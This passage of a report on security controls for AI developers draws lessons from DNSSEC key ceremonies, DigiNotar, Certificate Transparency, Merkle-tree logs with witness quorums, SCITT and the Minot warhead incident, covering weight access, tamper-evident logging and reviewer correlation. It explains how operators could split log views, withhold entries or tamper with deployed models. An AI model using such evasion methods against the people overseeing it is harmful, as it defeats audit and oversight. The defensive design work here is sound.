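The root zone key signing key (KSK) is kept at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and ceremonies normally alternate between them. At each site the key is inside a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without revealing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device. No officer may be affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN subsidiary that performs IANA's work, or with Verisign, the company that signs the root zone day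 to day. Three officers must stay in the room while the device is active.

Each officer holds a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, not a piece of the cryptographic key. The boxes contain the cards that activate the device. The policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it, so the protection comes from needing the physical cards. IANA's staff control the building and the safes, so staff and officers must act together to activate the device.

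IANA uses true key splitting for its backups. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts them, and five must come together to rebuild it. The 85% chance of a quorum in the table would be poor for a quarterly event, but it is easier to accept for backups that IANA should need only after a disaster. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. Under IANA's policy, if it loses track of a card or backup device while delivering a new key, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it. AI companies could apply the same rule to a checkpoint they have lost track of.

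### What happens at a ceremony

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* schedules the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo from 1 to 5 p.m., with check-in from 11:30 a.m., a debriefing afterwards, and the next day reserved in case of trouble. IANA publishes the script in advance. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns the roles, which include an administrator to run the ceremony, controllers for the safes, and internal and external witnesses. It also provides for "dual occupancy", meaning that nobody works in the secure area alone.

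The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) describes how people enter through fingerprint and retinal scanners, and nobody may come or go until the work is finished. The officers unlock their boxes and take out the cards. Anything that staff aren't watching continuously must be in a signed, sealed bag with a serial number. The signing computer runs an operating system that IANA publishes along with its hash, so outsiders can inspect the same software.

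In August the device produced four sets of signatures between 22:01 and 22:17 UTC, according to the logs. One set would move the root zone to a new key in October, two would back out of that change, and one would keep the old key. Because the participants authorised the reversal at the same time as the change, IANA would not have to reassemble three officers from around the world if the change went badly.

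Afterwards, IANA published footage from three cameras, the logs of the signing computer and the device, and a copy of the script annotated during the ceremony. The ceremonies are public, with live broadcasts and a few seats for observers, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*. Independent auditors also examine the controls, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page lists their public reports.

Ceremonies usually depart from their published script in some way, despite expert participants and months of preparation. On the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a crypto officer with two years in the role called one ceremony "the first ceremony with no exceptions to the script". If an AI company's records show no deviations in a year of critical changes, the company has probably stopped recording them.

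All this establishes who authorised the use of the key, but it doesn't check the contents of the root zone. If somebody enters a wrong address there, the lesser key will still sign it.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo were fitting newer locks to the safes when one safe wouldn't open. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. In *Root KSK Updates*, Kim Davies, who runs IANA, calls what followed one of the worst disaster scenarios IANA had considered. He reports that drilling into the lock took about 20 hours over two days and set off mechanisms designed to frustrate burglars. Staff took turns guarding the room, and the participants spent three extra nights in hotels. The ceremony took place four days late, the first delay in ten years.

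Internet users noticed nothing, because the February ceremony was to sign keys for April to June, which left IANA seven weeks to spare. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to its replica site in Virginia, as Davies told participants in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). IANA can use such a slow procedure because it never leaves the work until the last moment. Davies also promised more openness about maintenance on the safes, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (April 2026) includes a script for work on a safe and footage of it.

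By April 2020, pandemic travel restrictions were keeping officers from several countries at home at once, so the assumption that each independently had an 80% chance of attending no longer held. IANA considered drilling open three deposit boxes. Instead, officers posted their keys in tamper-evident bags, and ICANN staff stood in for them while the officers and the independent auditor watched online. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three months' worth. Having signatures ready so far ahead is dangerous, so IANA's policy is to withhold the later ones until they are due. Each signature may be valid for at most 21 days and may not normally expire more than 180 days ahead. These limits are the same precaution as putting an expiry date on an approval.

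Everyone in the room for that ceremony belonged to the organisation that the three-of-seven rule was meant to restrain. The officers could watch, object and check their sealed bags, but they could no longer stop the staff by staying away. IANA had designed for this kind of emergency access. In slides written before the ceremony, Davies said that the sites were built so that staff could operate the key in a disaster with too few officers present. He added that the conditions for doing so had "not been well defined".

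IANA has since put more of this in writing. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate instructions for when the sites or the officers are unavailable. Its *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* reserves an emergency change of key for cases where the key may be lost or stolen, and treats a late ceremony as a lesser incident. Writing down the conditions in advance makes it harder to call an inconvenience an emergency. But the staff still physically hold the device, the boxes and the drill. Against a determined operator, the ceremony is therefore partly a detective control, which relies on outsiders to notice that the operator acted without them.

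### The key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026 IANA replaced the root key for only the second time. The first replacement, in 2018, came a year late because ICANN stopped to investigate odd-looking measurements from resolvers. For the second, IANA generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware was reaching the end of its life, according to a timeline hosted by the Finnish network operators' group NOG.fi. IANA generated the replacement in April 2024.

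ICANN published the new root key for the domain name system in January 2025, 21 months before using it. It signed the announcement with the old key, so a resolver that follows the standard procedure starts trusting the new key after seeing it for about 30 days, and nobody has to update each resolver by hand. A resolver that can't update itself will reject every signed address once the old key is no longer used for signing.

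Four days after the switch to the new root zone key, ICANN said the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large outages, but it did find an administrator whose older Ubuntu mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered, and a user whose router had only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

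The reported faults came from machines that ICANN doesn't control and that, as at Knight, had never received the new version. Adding more witnesses in El Segundo would not have helped find them. The long notice period did far more than the witnesses to limit the number of faults. AI companies have the same problem when they change a model that other businesses' products depend on, and they usually give much shorter notice.

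### What a ceremony costs, and when to hold one

The main burden is people's time. If 15 people each give three days, including travel, one ceremony takes 45 working days and the year's four take 180. The signing itself took 16 minutes in August. The operator also has to maintain two secure sites with spare equipment and replace the devices as they age, and a hardware problem can waste an entire key, as one did in 2023.

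An AI company could not work this way for most changes. Engineers alter prompts, thresholds and training tasks many times a day, and a ceremony for each would push them towards the emergency route. Even the first release of a major model, which happens a few times a year, is a borderline case because the company can't always plan it a quarter ahead. A ceremony suits an event that is rare, predictable and hard to undo. Good candidates are:

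- creating or replacing the key that signs approved models
- sending a complete copy of the weights outside the company
- destroying the last copy of a checkpoint or of its logs
- changing who can approve critical changes

DNSSEC also shows how to extend this protection to frequent changes. Its root key signs only a few lesser keys each quarter, and those keys are used for the daily signing. An AI company could hold a quarterly ceremony to authorise a release key that expires after three months, then use that key, under ordinary two-person approval, to sign each new combination of weights, prompt and classifiers. A stolen release key would expire within three months, and the company could replace it without changing the master key.

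A company can use key splitting to protect an archived copy of its weights, by encrypting the copy and dividing the key among several officers. This doesn't work for the copy used to serve customers, because the serving machines need the decrypted weights continuously. The company has to protect that copy by limiting which programs and people can access those machines.

### What AI companies say about access to weights

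Anthropic said in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, that access to model weights needed authorisation from two parties. In August 2026 it said it had also reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with *standing access* (permission that is always on) to systems that contain weights or customer data. A thief who steals the password to an account without standing access must also obtain permission to reach those systems. Anthropic also says that it has retired some shared internal services and that automated review checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. This was part of a push in which it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

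Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the reduction, and its description would fit a cut from 500 to 400 as well as one from 500 to 5. The August account also doesn't mention the two-party rule. Anthropic plans an independent review with METR, but it will cover the summer's incidents, not access controls, so for now outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reduction.

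OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, "multi-party approval" and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. It does not state how many parties must approve, which actions need their approval or who can change the rule. Its description would still be true if an engineer needed a colleague's approval to copy the weights but could replace them alone.

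OpenAI says its security controls undergo "SOC 2 Type II" audits, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. It also cites certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These outside checks deserve more weight than a company's own statement. However, a company sets the scope of a SOC 2 audit by describing its own controls, and the full report normally goes only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework whether the auditors tested the approval rule for weights. IANA's outside reports are also limited to the controls they cover, but anyone who doubts them can watch the footage.

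Google has described a rule closer to what this section calls for, though this is also a company's account of its own practice. Its internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, checks where a program came from before the program can run in Google's data centres. Depending on the service's policy, a second person must have reviewed the code and a trusted build system must have produced the program. The machine that starts the job enforces the rule, so approval of one version doesn't let an engineer run another. The rule was built for code and configuration. Extending it to model weights would show which file ran and who approved it, but not how the model would behave.

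### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, is the usual standard for judging such claims. It defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
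| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND's advice includes keeping the weights in few places, giving fewer people access and guarding against insiders. Two-person approval matters most from SL3 up, where the company must assume that someone on its staff may be the attacker. At SL5, a state may be able to bribe or threaten both approvers, which is an argument for choosing them from separate organisations, as IANA does.

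A level is a judgement about a whole organisation, so no single control can establish it. OpenAI does not claim a level in its framework. Banerjee and Aarne think the industry has not fully adopted RAND's measures, and they want NIST to write voluntary standards that cover tampering at every stage of a model's development.

A company's two-person rule should cover tampering as well as theft. Someone tampering with a model may not need to read the weights, only to change which file the servers load. If reading the weights takes two people but choosing the version that goes live takes only one, the rule protects the company from theft better than it protects users from a tampered model.

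## How can a log be kept that its owner cannot quietly rewrite?

A two-person rule leaves a record of who requested a change and who approved it. That record is a file on a computer, and whoever administers the computer may be able to rewrite it without anyone noticing.

After the Friday edit to the reward weight, an ordinary log would contain a line with the time, the engineer's account name and the change from 0.2 to 2.0. The log's administrator can delete that line, change the name, add a backdated approval or switch logging off for ten minutes. An auditor who opens the file afterwards has nothing to compare it with. An intruder who gains the same access can do all of this too, as the Dutch company DigiNotar discovered in 2011.

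### DigiNotar's missing evidence

DigiNotar was a *certificate authority*, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. A website presents a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to a web address, and a browser accepts the certificate if an authority it trusts has signed it. Any trusted authority can sign a certificate for any address, so a break-in at one small company can endanger users of the largest sites.

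*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports an investigation of the DigiNotar breach for the Dutch Interior Ministry. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, the intruder entered the company's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and ended up controlling all eight. The investigators identified 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google's web addresses, to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that 300,000 internet addresses had checked that certificate with DigiNotar in August, over 99% of them Iranian.

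DigiNotar could not tell how many false certificates existed. It kept most of its logs on the compromised servers, and investigators found signs of tampering, so it could not rely on the absence of suspicious entries. The investigators also found serial numbers that matched none of the company's records and may belong to certificates nobody has discovered. DigiNotar also could not show when anyone had used the smart cards that activated its signing keys. IANA's ceremonies produce that kind of record.

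The Dutch government withdrew its trust from everything DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt that September, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. With a reliable list, cancelling the false certificates might have been enough.

### Write-once storage and hash chains

The simplest improvement is to send each entry straight to a machine that the administrator doesn't control. *Write-once storage* adds protection because it accepts new entries but blocks anyone from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. Either measure would probably have left the DigiNotar investigators with better evidence. But outsiders still have to trust whoever runs the storage. If that is the company itself, it can swap in another device that holds an altered log.

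Cryptography lets outsiders check the history themselves. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 3 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. They can hide the mismatch by recalculating entries 4 to 1,000, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. But this also changes the last hash in the chain, so an outsider who wrote down the old one, which is only 64 characters long, can detect a change to any entry made up to that point.

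Hash chains are slow to check, though. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of 1,000 entries, an outsider has to work through the 997 entries after it, and a busy company's log may have millions.

### A tree of eight entries

A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter. For a log of eight entries with hashes h1 to h8, the log software hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and does the same with the other pairs to get h34, h56 and h78. It then hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h56 with h78 to get h5678. Hashing these two together gives a single value, the *root*, which changes if any entry changes. The log's operator signs the root along with the number of entries, and outsiders need to keep only this *signed log summary*.

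Suppose an auditor has a copy of entry 3 and the signed log summary. The company supplies three hashes to prove that the entry is in the log.

| Step | The auditor has | The company supplies | The auditor calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h3, from the entry itself | h4 | h34 |
| 2 | h34 | h12 | h1234 |
| 3 | h1234 | h5678 | the root |

If the result equals the root in the summary, entry 3 was in the log when the operator signed. To pass off an altered entry, the company would have to find three hashes that combine with it to produce the same root, and nobody knows how to do that with a modern hash function.

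Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes.

While this *inclusion proof* concerns a single summary, a *consistency proof* connects two and shows that the later log contains every entry in the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Suppose Monday's summary covers six entries and Tuesday's covers eight. The company supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines the first two, which should give Monday's root. She then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with the result, which should give Tuesday's root. If somebody changed entry 2 on Monday night, h1234 changed too, so no single value for it will produce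 both roots. The auditor can run this check without seeing any of the entries.

### Two histories of the same log

A dishonest company can still keep two trees, an attack called a *split view*. For example, the company might send a copy of the weights to an outside server. It shows its engineers a tree that records the copy, because they know about it and would notice if the entry were missing. It shows the regulator a tree without that entry. Both trees only grow, so every proof that the engineers or the regulator ask for succeeds.

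The engineers and the regulator could expose the second tree by comparing roots, but they may never speak to each other. The operator may not know about the second tree. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that a thief who has the log's signing key can secretly show chosen victims a false log.

*Witnesses*, which here are independent servers rather than the people who watch IANA's ceremonies, make the comparison before anyone relies on the log. For each log, a witness stores the last summary it signed. The operator sends it a new summary with a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. Its signature includes the time, so readers can reject a summary that is too old. If the operator then sends a summary of the second tree, the check fails and the witness does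 not sign.

One honest witness would be enough if every reader relied on it, but then every reader would have to trust that one witness. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, a community site for people who build these logs, recommends using several witnesses and requiring signatures from a minimum number of them, called a *quorum*.

Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers accept a summary only if seven have signed it. Two conflicting summaries need a total of 14 signatures. If each witness signed only one summary, there would be at most ten signatures, so at least four witnesses must have signed both. In general, with *n* witnesses and a quorum of *k*, at least 2*k* − *n* must have signed both. An honest witness never does this, so the operator has to corrupt at least that many.

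| Signatures required, out of 10 | Witnesses that must have signed both views | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a log has ten witnesses and requires signatures from five, the operator can show one view to half of them and another to the rest without corrupting anyone. Requiring seven signatures prevents this even if three witnesses are corrupt, and those three can't stop the log by refusing to sign. This is an example of a general rule, cited by Syta and colleagues, that a group needs 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* that misbehave in any way. Their system collected signatures from 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds, so speed doesn't limit a log to ten witnesses.

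The bound is a number of servers, but the operator has to corrupt the people who run them. If one firm runs four of the ten witnesses, the operator needs only that firm's help to split the log.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

Certificate Transparency, prompted by the DigiNotar breach, was the first wide use of such logs. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs run by several independent organisations. Each log returns a signed, timestamped promise to include the certificate. Website owners have to check the logs themselves for certificates that name their addresses, because only they can know whether they asked for a certificate.

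An authority has little reason to publicise a certificate it issued by mistake, and an intruder has none. But many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof of submission to at least two logs, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains. Under this rule, these browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's false Google certificate unless the intruder had logged it, and Google might then have found it within hours.

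The system has weaknesses that newer logs try to avoid. Browsers accept a log's signed promise instead of checking an inclusion proof. Syta and colleagues calculated that a thief with the keys of one authority and two logs could defeat the system. Browser makers have also changed their rules. One of the two logs once had to be Google's, but Freddy Zhang, writing for Google's certificate authority in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), notes that this is no longer required.

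If an operator can't rewrite a log, it also can't correct errors in existing entries. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that in 2025 a software bug put incorrect data into one of the small Swiss operator's logs, at two entries out of more than four million. IPng Networks could not correct them, so it retired that log on 8 September and started another. An AI company would need to plan for the same problem. It can ordinarily fix a wrong entry by adding a later one that corrects it, but if the tree itself is damaged, the company has to close the log, publish its final summary and open a new one.

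### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had one of them and could intercept a user's traffic could have posed as the resolver, provided the user's software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software did by default, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not.

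Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its own systems and had entered the wrong address. Fina had also submitted the certificates to the public logs, where anyone could have found them, but nobody reported them for more than 18 months.

On 1 September 2025 someone posted about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News. Cloudflare received a private report the next day and another the day after, but its staff misjudged both. They took up the matter only after a report on a public mailing list, about 30 hours after the first private one. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid that day. Fina revoked the last of them on 4 September. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but could not rule it out, and it had only Fina's word that the matching private keys no longer existed.

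Cloudflare was well placed to notice unauthorised certificates, since it operates some of the public logs and runs a monitoring service that warns its customers about such certificates. Yet it wrote that it had "failed three times". Its system raised no alerts for certificates that name a numerical address instead of a domain. The alerts it did raise needed better filtering, because Cloudflare manages too many names for staff to review each certificate by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, the company had not switched them on for all its own domains.

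Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most DNS software doesn't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked for their most likely misuse.

The logs worked as designed. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates four checks: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same log, and that the entries themselves are harmless. Proofs and witnesses cover the first three. The fourth needs a monitor, someone who understands the entries and reads them promptly. Filippo Valsorda, who builds such logs, writes in a post on transparency.dev that they "are useless without monitoring". The monitor must read every entry, because an ordinary log can't prove that a search has returned all the matching ones.

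### Witnesses and standards in 2026

A company looking for independent witnesses for its log in 2026 would have found mostly test services. Google's TrustFabric team, which maintains much of the software behind these logs, tells people not to rely on its development witnesses for anything, runs its staging witness on a best-effort basis, and in April was still preparing its production witness, according to transparency.dev.

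IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises to support it until the end of 2029. In November its production witness was still under construction, with no launch date. The security firm Geomys also offers a staging witness, but warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* of "decent odds of encountering bugs". No alarm wakes staff if that witness goes down at night.

TrustFabric has also placed 15 purpose-built ArmoredWitness devices with custodians around the world, which makes the custodians harder to coerce. But all 15 depend on TrustFabric's reputation, and TrustFabric itself says the network needs more independent operators. A cautious estimate of the quorum bound would therefore count the 15 devices as closer to one witness.

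Even before these services mature, an AI company can send each day's signed log summary to its auditor, a government institute and a rival developer. Each can run the consistency check on an ordinary computer. Three is a small number of witnesses, but these three would be reluctant to cover for the company or for each other.

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a general version of Certificate Transparency called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes how it works. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a test result or a release approval. A *transparency service* checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns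 a *receipt*. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so anyone with the service's public key can verify it offline. The service must also log its admission rules, so an auditor can check whether the operator relaxed them before admitting an unusual statement.

If a service's signing key is stolen, the standard also allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. That makes sense after a real theft, but an operator could falsely claim one to drop awkward entries. Auditors should therefore keep the receipts and summaries they collected under the old key.

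The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust* (SCITT) working group does not yet have an agreed format for AI. In November, its document list showed 39 related drafts, about half of them about AI. One covers the release of model weights, and several cover records of what AI agents do. These were individual proposals that the group had not adopted. The standard interface for submitting statements was still with the editors.

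### What an AI company should log

Logging everything would repeat Cloudflare's mistake. If a company logs 1,000 changes a day and a person spends a minute on each, reading one day's entries takes nearly 17 hours. High-consequence changes should have a separate log, and each entry should contain enough detail for a reader to act on it.

| Event | What the entry should contain | What a reader can find out later |
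|---|---|---|
| Dataset edit | Root of a Merkle tree of the files, before and after; any change to the filters | Whether a particular file was in the training set |
| Reward change | Hashes of the old and new scoring code; the training job; the first checkpoint affected | Which checkpoints to discard |
| Weight export | Hash and size of the file; destination; both approvers | Whether a copy found elsewhere left by an approved route |
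| Release | Hashes of the weights, system prompt, classifiers and settings; the approval | Which combination the company approved, and when |
| Change to the list of approvers, or to the log's own rules | The old and new versions; both approvers | Whether someone loosened a rule just before using it |

The training job should write the reward entry itself when it restarts, because the engineer who edits the file can't know which checkpoint the edit will affect first.

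SCITT warns that statements may reach a log in a different order from the one in which people signed them. An approval dated Monday that enters the log on Thursday, after the release, may be genuine or forged, and the signature alone won't show which. The deployment program should therefore accept an approval only if it arrives with a receipt from the log.

Somebody also has to do the website owner's job. For many entries, the best candidate is the person whose account made the change. The company could send each engineer a short daily list of the changes made in their name. A thief who used a stolen account would then have to break into the owner's email too, or rely on the owner not reading the list.

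### Publishing proofs without publishing secrets

AI companies will not and should not publish their reward code or the destinations of their weights, but they can keep the log entries private and publish only the signed log summaries, each of which contains the number of entries and a root hash. When an auditor asks about a release, the company hands over the entry for that release with a proof of about 20 hashes, and the auditor checks it against a summary that the witnesses countersigned months earlier.

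Hashes can leak secrets if the contents are easy to guess. Suppose an entry records a new reward weight between 0.00 and 10.00, in steps of 0.01. Someone who knows the rest of the entry can hash all 1,001 possibilities to find the match. This is a practical concern because the inclusion proof for one entry reveals the hash of its neighbour. It can be prevented by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing that number only to people entitled to read the entry.

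The same method lets a company delete data. If a dataset entry refers to personal data that must be erased, the company can destroy the data and the random number and leave the hash in the log. The tree still works, and an auditor can see that something was there. SCITT allows such entries, in which a hash replaces contents that are too large or too sensitive to submit.

Even bare summaries reveal some information. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who compares a log's metadata with data stored elsewhere may be able to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. A rival who sees the number of entries jump every evening for a week may guess that a release is near. A company can hide such jumps by adding dummy entries so that the log grows at a steady rate.

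The serious drawback of private entries is that the company chooses which ones to show. It could answer every question with a valid proof for a flattering entry and never mention the others. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the entries herself. If the signed summary covers 365,000 entries, she can draw random numbers in that range and require the company to open those entries. The company can't claim that entry 214,006 doesn't exist, because the summary counts it. She should ask for every entry that records a high-consequence change.

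### Missing entries and false ones

No proof can reveal an event that nobody logged. SCITT acknowledges that issuers may register some statements and withhold others, and it advises readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt. AI companies can enforce this advice for releases, because every release passes through the deployment program, which can refuse to load a model without a receipt. Other changes have no such check. An engineer who types a new reward weight into the command that starts a training job, or a thief who copies the weights through a forgotten server, may never use the software that writes to the log.

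To find such gaps, an auditor has to compare the log with records that other people keep for other reasons. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and copying it out of the building ought to show in the network team's traffic figures. If a terabyte went out on a day when the log has no export, someone needs to explain the transfer. A change to one number in a settings file leaves no such trace, so the auditor has to rely on the training job's own log, as with the Friday edit.

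False entries are an even harder problem. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. If an engineer records "safety tests passed" after testing the wrong checkpoint, the log will preserve the error, even with seven countersignatures. Public logs accepted Fina's certificates even though they named a fictional company in Zagreb called TEST D.D.

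Even a false entry in such a log has some value to an investigator, because its author can't revise it later. After an accident, a company may be tempted to add a missing test result or make a hasty approval look careful, but it can only add a correction that shows the date it was made.

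## How well do human reviewers catch rare bad changes?

A company can require a second person to approve every critical change and keep a log to prove that each approval happened. It is harder to tell whether that person would have noticed a problem. Much of the best evidence on this comes from people who handle weapons, search luggage, read X-rays and give medicines.

### Six warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a US Air Force B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads more than 1,400 miles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without the crew knowing they were aboard. Nobody noticed they were missing for over 36 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing on the incident.

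The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after replacing their warheads with dummy payloads. Each bomber carried two racks, called pylons, of six missiles each. Missiles with warheads look the same from outside as missiles with dummies, so a checker has to shine a flashlight into a small window and read the label.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot had swapped one of the two pylons for another whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the documents they worked from every day. The Air Force's own inquiry, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (Raaberg, 2007), found that staff ignored the printed weekly schedule and used slides prepared by a very junior airman. The slides still listed the original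 pylon, G2203, whose missiles contained warheads. The mistake then spread from the slides to the wing's approved schedule, so the crew that came to collect G2203 on 29 August was following an official document.

Procedure called for four checks of the payload before take-off.

| Who should have checked | What they should have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Crew that opened the store | Read the label on every missile before any other work began | Had G2203 out of the store within 22 minutes; a full check takes about 45 |
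| Tow team | Confirm the payload before moving the pylon | Hooked up and drove off |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Confirm the payload before accepting it | Signed for the missiles |
| Navigator | Check all twelve missiles | Looked at one, on the pylon with the dummies |

The Defense Science Board counted the crew chief's check as required, but Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, found no such requirement for a flight that everyone expected to be non-nuclear.

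Each group could assume that another had done the checks. Some witnesses told Raaberg that tow drivers skipped their own check once they had confirmed that the opening crew had done it, but he found no credible evidence that anyone had told the drivers in this case that it was done. The controller who authorised the move had software that would have shown the warheads, but testified that controllers did not usually check it at that stage. The sergeant who took charge at the store said he had not seen his colleague using a flashlight or checklist, so he asked whether G2203 was "good to go", and the colleague said it was. Raaberg wrote that the staff who planned the work "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received".

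One specialist did object, telling a colleague by phone that pylon G2203 had not been through her shop and was not ready to move. He promised to get back to her and checked a schedule, which did not list the pylon. He then called the team at the store, who said he had the wrong schedule. A second schedule and some notes on a whiteboard matched what they said, so he let the move go ahead and never called her back. He relied on more paperwork to settle the disagreement, although inspecting the pylon with a flashlight would have settled it in seconds.

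The checks had been weakening for years. To save time, crews had begun hooking up the trailer while the first inspection was still under way. Staff at Minot had once marked dummy missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed form with serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands. Some of the other crews the Defense Science Board interviewed did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant looking at it. Nobody above the wing level had properly reviewed these changes.

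Inspections had given little warning of the mistake. The Minot wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, and Raaberg found no pattern in the reports. The closest thing to a warning was an unannounced test in June 2007, when a two-person crew failed on exactly these procedures. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on the day of the mistake.

The bomber stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours before a handling crew, following its checklist, looked through the missiles' windows and found the nuclear warheads. Raaberg told senators that about 25 people had failed in some duty by then.

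Like the Knight and CrowdStrike accidents, the Minot incident can't show how often such checks work. But engineers who approve changes are in much the same position as the people responsible for the checks at Minot. Both groups handle many routine items, the dangerous one looks ordinary, and each person knows that someone else will check too.

### When two reviewers miss the same things

The four checks at Minot were probably not independent. All the checkers believed that the missiles carried dummy warheads, so whatever led one of them to skip the check was likely to affect the others. If each checker had independently missed one error in ten, all four would have missed the same error only once in 10,000 times.

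A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same bad changes. Suppose each misses a share *p* of bad changes, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if the reviewers always miss the same changes). The share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If each reviewer misses 10%, both miss 1% when the misses are independent. When the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%.

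| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Bad changes that both miss | How many times fewer than one reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 55% of the bad changes that the first missed. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts the number that get through by less than half. Reducing the correlation can help more than reducing each reviewer's miss rate. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 leaves 1.9% of bad changes undetected, compared with 2.6% if both miss rates are halved to 5% and the correlation stays at 0.5.

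People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. Some parts of a problem are harder, and most people make mistakes on them. Two engineers on the same team, with the same training and deadline, probably have more in common than those students did.

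### People miss what they rarely see

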